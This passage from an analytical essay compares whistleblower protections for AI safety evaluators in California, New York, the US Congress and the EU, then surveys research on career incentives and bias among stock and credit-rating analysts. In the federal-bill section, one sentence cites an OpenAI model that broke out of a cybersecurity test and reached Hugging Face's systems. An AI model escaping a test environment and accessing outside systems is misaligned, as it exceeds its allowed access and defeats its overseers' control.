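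The rules of proof favour the employee. If a company dismisses an evaluator after a protected report, the evaluator must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the evaluator anyway. A court can issue a temporary order against the company before trial, and must consider whether retaliation would frighten other staff. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

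LawAI notes that the state itself can impose a penalty of at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. That is about one week of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. By comparison, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

### When an evaluator thinks a rating is too low

Suppose a company publishes a report that rates the risk of its model helping someone make a biological weapon as very low, but the evaluator who ran the tests puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help over the next year at 2%. The report's authors followed the company's procedures and sincerely believe their rating.

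SB 53 probably protects an evaluator who reports a danger to a manager or the attorney general, if test results give reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. Evidence that novices completed difficult laboratory steps with a model's help would be much stronger grounds than general unease. But the law sets no minimum probability for a "material" risk, so the evaluator cannot know in advance whether a 2% probability is enough. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting.

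The evaluator could instead report the rating as a misleading statement. This is harder because SB 53 exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. An evaluator who had seen the company reach a more alarming conclusion in a private draft would have a stronger case. Employees outside the safety team can also report a suspected breach of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law.

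SB 53 less clearly protects an employee who challenges a rating of how much AI speeds up research, such as the one METR disputed in Anthropic's August 2026 report. Faster research is not one of the three routes to catastrophe in the law, so the employee would have to connect it to one of them or argue that the company had misdescribed how it manages catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would not protect the evaluator who published the disagreement. The press and the public are not among the permitted recipients of disclosures, and LawAI found no explicit exception even for imminent danger. The company could try to enforce its confidentiality agreement or dismiss the evaluator for breaking it.

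METR is not on the list either. An Anthropic employee who confides in METR's embedded staff depends mainly on the company's promise that such conversations are welcome. The METR staff have even less protection under SB 53 because they are not Anthropic's employees. They would have no claim under the law if Anthropic withdrew their access over an unwelcome finding.

Even a protected report may achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the evaluator cannot make any of them act.

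### New York, Congress and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which sets similar transparency rules for AI developers, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill had a section against retaliation, as Whistleblower Network News reported, but the final version, signed in March 2026, has no whistleblower protections, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Staff in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* covers former employees and individual contractors, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" even if fewer than 50 people are at risk. It applies whether or not reporting the problem is part of the employee's job, which matters to evaluators because their job is to find problems. Before going to a public body, an employee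 must usually try to tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to fix the problem. An evaluator who has already objected to a draft report may have met this requirement.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, including anonymously, through the office's online portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November, the office announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

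Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would let AI workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and entitle those who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*, 2026). That month two of the sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

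They prefer the federal bill's standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, to California's catastrophe threshold of 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to show that the danger met California's threshold, but could more plausibly have called it substantial and specific.

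Congress could also weaken existing protections. A bipartisan draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The European Union extended its 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also forbids retaliation against an organisation that a whistleblower works for, which could help an outside body whose researcher reports a breach.

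The directive covers breaches of law, so the evaluator in the example would need more than a difference of opinion. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a careless assessment could breach that duty. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act within three months (six in some cases) or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An evaluator employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce these rights against a Californian employer.

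| | California SB 53 | New York's general law | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | AI employees; also contractors in the defence bill version | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants |
| Covers a danger that breaks no law | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
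| Covers going public | No | No | No | Under some conditions |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force; the RAISE Act adds no protection | Not yet law in August 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |

No employee appears to have publicly filed a lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Employees may have made reports to the attorney general without the public knowing, since these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general's office must publish anonymised summaries of them each year, starting in 2027.

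The best-known complaint about compliance with SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. An employee with reasonable cause to make the same allegation to the attorney general would have been protected, even if OpenAI turned out to be right. In July 2024, whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators.

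Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another possible source of legal protection. Employees of listed companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 if they report suspected securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An evaluator could use this law if they believe Anthropic has misled investors about a model's dangers, but not if they think the company has honestly misjudged them.

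### Trade secrets and security

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed protection for most of them. San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for the changes, but Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, said companies feared that whistleblowers would expose trade secrets and cause bad publicity. Gandhi thought that the more people the law covered, the more would use it unfairly.

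Secrecy can also protect the public. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions for making one, and details of a company's security could help someone steal the model. These are good reasons for some limits on what employees can publish.

Trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security are weaker reasons for stopping a contractor from going to the attorney general. That office must strongly consider all three before it passes a report on, and a contractor's report would reveal no more than an employee's. Critics also point to aviation, car manufacturing and railways, where San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws protect contractors and let people report hazards before anyone is hurt. Governor Newsom's expert panel had recommended covering contractors and third parties in AI.

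Federal trade secret law gives some immunity to people who disclose secrets to the government in confidence. But the disclosure must be solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law, so an evaluator worried about a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. SB 53 doesn't protect publication of either technical details or conclusions, though the companies' argument is much stronger against publishing technical details than against publishing only a conclusion, such as "I think this rating is too low".

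### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Laws like SB 53 are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but economists have studied whistleblowers in corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. This figure relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, perhaps because they expected the same treatment. It also excludes employees who raised a problem internally and saw it fixed. It still suggests that exposing a large fraud under one's own name usually hurt the employee's career.

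Dyck and colleagues also compared industries where employees could expect a reward for exposing fraud with industries where they could not. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily staff can see false bills.

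Later research supports the idea that rewards encourage people to report. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared parts of the United States where court rulings had made the False Claims Act more or less favourable to whistleblowers. People filed more cases where the financial incentives were stronger, and a larger share ended in settlements, which makes it less likely that the rewards merely attracted weak claims. The SEC has had a scheme since 2011 that pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. It received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 financial year and more than 18,000 in 2023, though these counts do not show how many tips were useful.

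*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which rewards made participants more likely to report wrongdoing and did not noticeably weaken their other motives. Participants who knew that others would judge them reported less often if those others could not easily see the harm, and more often if they could. An AI evaluator who warns of a catastrophe that has not happened is in the first situation, because others cannot easily see the harm.

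A similar reward under SB 53, set at 30% of the largest penalty for one violation, would be $300,000, a small fraction of what the average Anthropic employee may hold in shares. There would be no penalty to share if the company had honestly underestimated the risk. Rewards worked in health care partly because investigators could prove the fraud and recover large sums, but an evaluator's estimate of a rare catastrophe seldom leads to proof of fraud or a large recovery.

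Protection from retaliation has its own weaknesses. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) studied whistleblower complaints from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to a judge. Many lost on legal questions, such as whether the law covered them at all. Uncertainty over who is a "covered employee" under SB 53 could cause the same problem.

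Trevor Murray's case is especially close to an evaluator's situation. As a strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, he had to certify that his published research reflected his own views. He told his manager that colleagues on the trading side were pressing him to skew his research, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2024, ruling that he did not have to prove the bank intended to retaliate. In 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial because of an error in the jury instructions. By then Murray had been litigating for more than a decade under a rule of proof much like the one in SB 53.

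### Proving a slower promotion

Murray could at least point to a dismissal, but the reason for a dismissal can be hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive who had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. She denied the accusation. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that this was retaliation, and other staff may draw their own conclusions.

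Retaliation is harder to prove when an evaluator is passed over for promotion than when the evaluator loses the job. Suppose 2% of staff normally lose their jobs in a year, and retaliation would raise a dissenter's risk to 20%. Suppose also that 30% are normally promoted, and retaliation would reduce a dissenter's chance to 20%. An observer who starts out thinking retaliation as likely as not should raise that estimate to about 91% if the dissenter loses the job, but only to about 53% if the dissenter is not promoted.

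| What happens to the dissenter | Chance without retaliation | Chance with retaliation | Probability of retaliation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| Not promoted | 70% | 80% | 53% |

These figures are invented, but the contrast would hold wherever dismissal is rare and missing a promotion is common. Most people who miss a promotion have done nothing to annoy anyone, so missing one is weak evidence of retaliation by itself. An evaluator would need more evidence, such as a manager's message or a sudden drop in ratings after a dissenting report.

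SB 53 bans retaliation without defining it. California's general whistleblower law covers dismissal, demotion and "other adverse action", according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), and the state's courts have accepted that damage to someone's promotion prospects can be serious enough to count. The European directive explicitly lists withheld promotions, negative references and blacklisting. It also presumes that harm following a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, which would considerably help an employee challenging a missed promotion.

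A loss of influence is even harder to challenge in court. A manager can stop inviting an evaluator to early discussions, assign the next important model to someone else, or give the evaluator's comments less weight. Each of these choices may have a reasonable explanation, and none has to reduce the evaluator's pay. But the company would lose the dissenting view when it could most easily change a decision.

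References create a similar problem after someone leaves. New York's law forbids employers to harm a former employee's future job prospects in retaliation, but a lukewarm reference given by phone leaves little evidence. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, told The Information in 2023 that she had been "terrified that I was never going to get a job in tech again". San Francisco Public Press noted that AI whistleblowers who testified to Congress or signed the Right to Warn letter have continued their careers, while some Meta whistleblowers faced years of unemployment. The AI whistleblowers were unusually prominent, so their experience may not show what a junior evaluator should expect.

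Researchers could detect slower promotion among dissenters by comparing many people, even when no individual could prove it. To reliably detect a fall in the promotion rate from 30% to 20%, they would need roughly 290 dissenters and 290 similar colleagues who had not dissented. AI companies are unlikely to have that many dissenting evaluators, and none has published the promotion records of those it has.

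## Stock analysts: promotion for accuracy and for optimism

Researchers have been able to measure how dissent affects stock analysts' careers. Thousands of analysts publish dated forecasts under their own names, and researchers can also use the databases that collect these forecasts to see when an analyst changes employer or stops forecasting.

### What analysts do and who gains from optimism

The analysts in these studies work for brokerages, which buy and sell shares for clients. An analyst typically follows about nine companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings per share, and advises clients to buy, hold or sell each stock. Fund managers are the most important readers, and they often pay for research by trading through the brokerage that produced it.

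Optimistic research brings brokerages more trading. As Hong and Kubik explain in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), it attracts new buyers, while few investors are willing to bet against a stock. Many large brokerages are also investment banks, which companies pay to underwrite new shares, or sell them to the public. The bankers who do this want forecasts that support a high price. Company managers also like favourable forecasts, and analysts depend on these managers for information. *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 365 analysts and found that they relied heavily on private conversations with management. An analyst who annoys a company therefore risks losing access, as METR does if it annoys an AI lab.

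Analysts also have a reason to be accurate. Each year the magazine Institutional Investor asks fund managers to vote for the best analysts, and the top three in each industry become "All-Americans", which usually brings higher pay. Analysts lobby for votes, but skill at forecasting and picking stocks is among the main things voters look for.

Forecasts let researchers measure dissent separately from error. Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share. One analyst forecasts $1.00, another forecasts $1.10, and the company earns $1.05. Both are wrong by five cents, but only the second departs from the consensus, making what economists call a "bold" forecast. If employers cared only about accuracy, the two analysts would be equally likely to keep their jobs.

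### Experience and the cost of a bold forecast

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) made this comparison statistically in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. With accuracy held equal, bold forecasts also put inexperienced analysts' jobs at greater risk. In the example, a newcomer who forecast $1.10 would run a greater risk than one who forecast $1.00, even though both forecasts were equally wrong.

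Inexperienced analysts behaved as if they knew this, staying closer to the consensus, forecasting early less often and revising their forecasts more often. This pattern supports the theory of reputational herding over Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers exaggerate their own information to look like fast learners.

Caution alone would be weak evidence of career concerns, because beginners know less and may be right to learn from others. The pattern of job losses is stronger evidence, but employers may be reacting to poor reasoning rather than to unusual forecasts. They read the whole report behind a forecast, and a beginner's unusual forecast may be badly reasoned but accurate by luck. Some of those who left may also have gone to better jobs, but researchers find it hard to track analysts who leave the profession.

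Even experienced analysts seem to become more cautious when they change employer. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior*, a 2026 article in the Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance, reports that analysts herd strongly after a job move, possibly because the workplace is unfamiliar. It reports no significant overall effect on accuracy. An experienced AI evaluator who has just changed labs might be similarly reluctant to dissent.

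Inexperienced analysts sometimes take risks with bold forecasts, though. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang treated the All-American poll and competition within each brokerage as contests. Using data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely to become bolder than those who were ahead, and that the difference was larger among inexperienced analysts. An analyst who expects to lose has less reason to fear standing out, so a bold forecast can reflect either desperation or good information.

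### Whether boldness is informative

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classified forecast revisions as bold or herding. A revision was bold if the new forecast was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both. If an analyst had forecast $1.00 and the consensus was $1.10, a new forecast of $1.15 or $0.95 would be bold, and one of $1.05 would be herding.

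Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. They were less likely to do so if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts, and Clement and Tse concluded that they contained more of the analysts' private information and were more useful to investors.

Their result does not mean that telling analysts to be bolder would make them more accurate. When dissent is risky, people tend to dissent only when they have good evidence, which raises the average quality of the dissent others see. An employer who made dissent safer would probably hear more correct warnings and more mistaken ones.

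Moderately weak dissent can still improve a group's judgement. Suppose ten analysts make independent errors of about 10 cents each. Their average will typically be off by about 3 cents, because many of the errors cancel out. If nine copy the first, the average will be off by about 10 cents, and readers will see ten forecasts that contain one analyst's information. *Classifying Forecasts* (2024) links a mix of forecasting styles, including contrarian ones, to a more accurate consensus.

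Researchers disagree about how much analysts herd overall. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* predicts that if analysts want to resemble one another, their forecasts will move closer together when more analysts cover a company. Data from a natural experiment supported this prediction. But Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found that analysts on average gave their own information too much weight, especially when it was more favourable than the consensus.

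Both results could be true if analysts find it easier to dissent with an optimistic forecast than with a pessimistic one. An analyst with unusually good news about a company can please the brokers and the company's managers by exaggerating it, whereas one with bad news has reason to tone it down. Counting bold forecasts without separating the optimistic from the pessimistic would miss this difference.

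### Promotion for accuracy and for optimism

Hong and Kubik studied the direction of dissent using forecasts by 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on analysts' pay, so they measured success by moves between brokerages. Each year they classed the ten brokerages with the most All-Americans as high-status and the rest as low-status. Top brokerages such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch paid much more, in some cases over $15 million a year, so moving to one was usually a promotion.

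To measure accuracy, they ranked everyone who followed the same stock, giving the best forecaster 100 points and the worst zero, and averaged each analyst's scores over three years. To measure optimism, they calculated how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the other forecasts for the same stock. An analyst had to be above that average on only about 65% of their stocks to rank among the most optimistic tenth. The least optimistic tenth were above it on about 31% or fewer.

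In a typical year, 7.8% of the experienced analysts at high-status brokerages moved down and 2.7% of those at low-status brokerages moved up. The table shows how these chances differed for analysts with extreme records. The optimism figures control for accuracy.

| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% lower, but uncertain | 41% higher |
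| Most optimistic tenth | 38% lower | 90% higher |
| Least optimistic tenth | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Hong and Kubik write in their introduction that the most accurate analysts were 52% more likely to move up. In their detailed results, that figure is 41%, and 52% is the reduction for the least accurate analysts.

Brokerages rewarded accuracy, contrary to what many of their critics believed. But among equally accurate analysts, optimists had about a 5.2% chance of promotion each year, compared with 2.7% for a typical analyst. The optimists' advantage was larger than that of the most accurate forecasters.

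The estimates rest on few job moves. The average rates imply about 145 moves down and 170 moves up in the data. If optimism made no difference, the most optimistic tenth would account for about 15 of each. The promotion result barely reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to far more than 90%.

Hong and Kubik found no clear penalty for pessimists, but this offers limited reassurance to anyone with bad news to report. They studied only analysts with at least three years of forecasts, which left out the newcomers for whom bold forecasts are most dangerous. Their measure of moving down also excludes analysts who left the profession. And a pessimist who keeps the same job while optimists get promoted still has a worse career than they do.

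Employers also seemed to judge analysts against one another. The size of an analyst's errors barely predicted job moves when Hong and Kubik used it in place of the analyst's rank. Comparing analysts makes sense because some companies' earnings are much harder to forecast than others. It also means that an error shared by everyone who follows a stock does little harm to an analyst's career, which fits Keynes's remark about failing conventionally.

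A public reputation gave analysts some protection. Poor accuracy raised the yearly chance of moving down by 5.2 percentage points for ordinary analysts but by only 1.6 points for All-Americans. Fund managers gave the All-American award, so employers did not control the standing it brought, though that standing could also protect careless work.

Results for accuracy were similar when brokerages reassigned stocks among their own analysts. The least accurate analysts were over 20% more likely than others to lose coverage of a prominent stock, such as Microsoft, but no more likely to lose coverage of an ordinary one. Optimists seemed somewhat more likely to keep prominent stocks, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

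### Underwriting and the boom of the late 1990s

If brokerages rewarded optimism because it helped them sell shares, optimism should have mattered more for stocks the brokerage had underwritten. Hong and Kubik counted a stock as underwritten for the first year or two after the analyst's employer led its sale to the public. Such stocks made up only about 3% of those an average analyst covered.

Poor accuracy raised the yearly chance of moving down by about six percentage points for an analyst who followed no underwritten stocks, and by about two points less for one whose list was 5% underwritten stocks. Optimism reduced that chance by 1.7 points for the first analyst and by about three points more than that for the second. Both differences were statistically significant only at a looser standard than researchers usually use, but both were in the direction that a conflict of interest would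 produce.

The stock market boom seems to have had a similar effect. Being among the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996, and by 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Optimism lowered that chance by about two points in the first period and four in the second, though the difference could be random. Brokerages had more to gain from selling shares during the boom, and clients who were making money may have complained less about bad forecasts.

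Optimistic analysts at smaller brokerages, which did little underwriting, were also more likely to move up. Hong and Kubik therefore thought that regulators who looked only at underwriting were too narrowly focused, because a brokerage can earn commissions by promoting any stock.

### What job moves cannot show about motive

In Hong and Kubik's best-known example, Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen with Henry Blodget. According to press accounts they cite, Cohen used valuation models and could not accept the earnings internet companies projected, while Blodget was happy to go along with them. The story suggests Merrill Lynch wanted optimism, but it does not show that Blodget's forecasts were insincere.

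The statistics have the same limitation. An analyst who sincerely expects companies to do well will be promoted as readily as one who exaggerates to please the bankers. Top brokerages could then fill up with honest optimists through selection alone.

Brokerages may also have promoted optimists for traits that tend to accompany optimism, such as energy or skill with clients. Hong and Kubik point out that writing a convincing optimistic report takes some ability, because the analyst has to support the high forecast with a business model and other projections. Some analysts may also have moved to smaller brokerages by choice. Determining why an analyst moved would require the employers' records and the pay offers, which the database does not contain.

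Using pay records from one major investment bank, Groysberg, Healy and Maber (2011), in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?*, found that analysts earned more if they were All-Stars, contributed to investment banking or covered a larger set of stocks. They found no evidence that pay depended on the accuracy of earnings forecasts, although accuracy was related to which analysts left the bank. Good forecasting may therefore have helped analysts keep their jobs without increasing their pay.

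Even this limited reward for accuracy depends on quarterly earnings reports, which soon show when an analyst has been too optimistic. Judgements of catastrophic risk from AI are rarely tested this way.

### Forecasting the profits of a possible employer

Analysts who cover banks sometimes forecast the earnings of companies that might hire them. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) studied 228 such analysts between 1999 and 2006. Each followed at least one company with a stock research department, which could offer them a job, and at least one without, so the study could compare how the same analyst treated the two kinds of company. Analysts at the top brokerages had less to gain from moving, so the study left them out of this group and instead used them as a benchmark for normal bias.

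Measured against that benchmark, the analysts' first forecasts of the year were 9% more optimistic for possible employers than for other companies, and their last forecasts were 22.6% more pessimistic. This sequence suits a bank's managers, because a high forecast early in the year makes the bank look good and a low one just before it announces its results is easy to beat. Someone who looked for career bias only as optimism would have mistaken the later forecasts for independent ones.

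The pattern seemed to help careers. In a separate sample of 468 analysts who changed brokerages, those who made more pessimistic late forecasts about possible employers were more likely to move up. Early optimism made no clear difference. However, brokerages appear in the data only as codes, so Horton and colleagues could not tell whether any analysts had joined a bank whose earnings they had forecast.

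A 2014 study by Lourie examined analysts who went to work for companies they had covered. Before moving, these analysts gave their future employers more favourable recommendations and higher price targets, but showed no consistent bias in their earnings forecasts. They may have been more careful with earnings because anyone could soon check those forecasts. If so, career bias should be a greater concern in judgements that are hard to check, such as a rating of "low" for a catastrophic risk.

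### The settlement of 2003

After the internet boom ended, regulators accused large investment banks of publishing biased research to win banking business. The Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity* records that New York settled with Merrill Lynch in April 2002. In April 2003 ten firms agreed to the wider Global Research Settlement without admitting or denying the charges. A federal judge approved the $1.4 billion deal that October, and two more firms joined in 2004.

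Blodget agreed to pay $4 million and Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, $15 million. Both accepted permanent bans from the securities industry, also without admitting or denying the charges. According to the SEC, the firms had to make several changes to how they managed analysts:

- They had to put research and investment banking in separate places, with separate budgets, managers and legal staff.
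- Investment bankers could no longer evaluate analysts, influence their pay or choose which companies they covered.
- The quality and accuracy of research had to determine a significant part of an analyst's pay, and firms had to document their pay decisions.
- Analysts could not help the firm compete for investment banking work.
- Each firm had to publish its analysts' forecasts and ratings every quarter, and explain its reasons when it stopped covering a company.

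The firms also had to spend $432.5 million on independent research and offer it to their customers for five years. Each firm bought from at least three independent providers, but a consultant had the final say over what to buy. An independent monitor checked each firm's compliance after 18 months. The regulators were therefore trying to change both who judged the analysts and what other opinions investors could read.

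### How recommendations changed and what bias remained

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Analysts became less likely to recommend buying a stock, and their buy recommendations became more informative. Analysts whose employers had a banking relationship with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend buying its shares, but they were still reluctant to recommend selling them.

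The reforms thus seem to have reduced false praise more than they encouraged criticism. But many brokerages switched from five-level to three-level rating scales at about the same time, which makes ratings from before and after the reforms harder to compare. The market had also crashed, so analysts would probably have recommended fewer stocks even without new rules.

Bias seems to have grown among analysts who covered possible employers. Horton and colleagues compared forecasts from 1999 to 2002 with those from 2004 to 2006. For possible employers, the first forecasts of the year became 16.8% more optimistic and the last 15.5% more pessimistic. The researchers suggest that the settlement made jobs scarcer, which gave analysts more reason to please each possible employer. Investment banking profits could no longer subsidise research, and investment banks cut their research spending by more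 than 40% from 2000 levels. They employed 15% to 20% fewer analysts and reduced pay by a third or more.

The crash could account for some of these cuts, and Horton and colleagues cannot fully separate the settlement's effect from those of other changes in those years. They repeated the test without companies that had lost analysts, in case weaker competition between forecasters was the cause, and got similar results.

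The reforms may also have driven away some of the best analysts. Research published by the Cato Institute linked the new rules to a "brain drain" of top analysts, whose annual pay had fallen to about a quarter of its 2000 peak by 2008. The rules were not the only cause, since 2008 was also the year of the financial crisis. In a statement carried by Markets Media, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda blamed the settlement for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies. Robert Cook, the head of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed that coverage had shrunk but attributed this to several factors.

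### The end of the settlement

On December 5, 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions (SEC, 2025). The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*. The largest banks now follow FINRA's Rule 2241, which the SEC approved in 2015 and also applies to more than 250 other firms. The rule still bars investment bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and it bars analysts from soliciting investment banking business.

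The main loss is the settlement's requirement that a chaperone, usually from the legal or compliance staff, oversee communications between analysts and bankers. Banks had complained that this prevented harmless contact. For example, Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that they wanted bankers to be able to listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's management. FINRA's rule lets each firm decide when a chaperone is necessary.

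Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, objected in the Wall Street Journal that analysts might become corrupt again. He cited an analyst at a firm not covered by the settlement who had improperly sought work on a share offering in 2014. Cook replied that analysts at several firms covered by the settlement had done the same on that offering, and that FINRA had punished both groups under its own rules. Cook was defending rules that his organisation wrote, but the case shows that the settlement did not stop analysts from seeking business. The case is weaker evidence about chaperones, because enforcement records do not include the conversations that bankers avoided while someone was listening.

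## Credit rating analysts: the next job and the next promotion

Credit analysts judge whether borrowers will repay their debts. Most highly rated borrowers do repay, so a rating can be too generous for years before anyone notices, whereas a stock analyst's bad forecast soon becomes clear from quarterly results. In this respect, rating credit is closer than forecasting stocks to judging catastrophic risk from AI. Economists have followed credit analysts' careers inside the rating agencies and into the banks whose securities they rated, and disagree about whether the hope of a job at a bank makes ratings worse or better.

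### How an agency makes a rating, and who pays

Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of the world's credit ratings. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to D, for a borrower in default. Plus and minus signs mark finer steps, called notches. Bonds rated below BBB− are called junk. Many pension funds are not allowed to buy them, so a borrower has reason to want a high rating even if investors learn nothing new from it.

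When a company asks for a rating, the agency assigns a small team of analysts to study the company, meet its managers and propose a rating to a committee, which votes on it. The agency tells the company the result and the reasons before publishing the rating. *Does rating analyst subjectivity affect corporate debt pricing?* (Fracassi, Petry and Tate, 2016) points out that this process gives analysts considerable discretion and repeated contact with managers. The committee can stop one analyst from setting a rating alone, but its other members probably know less about the company than the analysts who studied it.

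The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating. Until about 1970 the agencies sold ratings to investors, but investors could easily pass a rating on to others who had not paid. Issuers needed ratings to sell their bonds, so the agencies began charging them instead.

An agency can therefore lose money by giving bad news. In May 2015 Moody's downgraded Chicago's debt to junk. About a week later, the city left Moody's out of an $800 million refinancing and hired S&P, Fitch and the smaller agency Kroll, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Chicago Doesn’t Hire Moody’s to Rate Its Latest Debt Refinancing* (2015). Herpfer and Maturana (2020), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower to downgrade companies whose borrowing costs would rise automatically after a downgrade, especially companies that were among their most profitable clients. The US government sued S&P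 in 2013 for fraud in its ratings of mortgage securities from 2004 to 2007, according to White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. S&P later paid about $1.4 billion to settle that case and similar state lawsuits.

Analysts can gain or lose a promotion at the agency or a better-paid job elsewhere, but they don't personally lose the client's fee when they write a downgrade. Their career prospects don't always depend on what is good for the agency. An analyst who hopes to join a particular bank may favour it at the expense of the agency's reputation, and an agency may hold back an analyst who correctly downgraded a client it wants to keep. Restricting analysts' later jobs could reduce favouritism towards future employers, but it wouldn't stop agencies from penalising analysts for correct downgrades.

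### How much a rating depends on the analyst

Fracassi and colleagues matched 44,829 rating announcements on 1,721 US companies, made between 2000 and 2011, to the analysts responsible. When more than one agency rated a company, the agencies disagreed about half the time, by an average of 1.28 notches. The researchers compared each analyst only with analysts at other agencies who were rating the same company in the same quarter, and checked whether the analyst tended to be more generous or stricter than those peers across all the companies they shared.

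Which analysts rated a company explained 27% to 30% of the differences between agencies' ratings of it, while which agency they worked for explained only about a tenth as much. Better private information probably doesn't explain the analysts' effect, because it would make an analyst more positive about some companies and more negative about others, and individual analysts leaned consistently in one direction. The committee vote evidently did not remove the individual analyst's influence.

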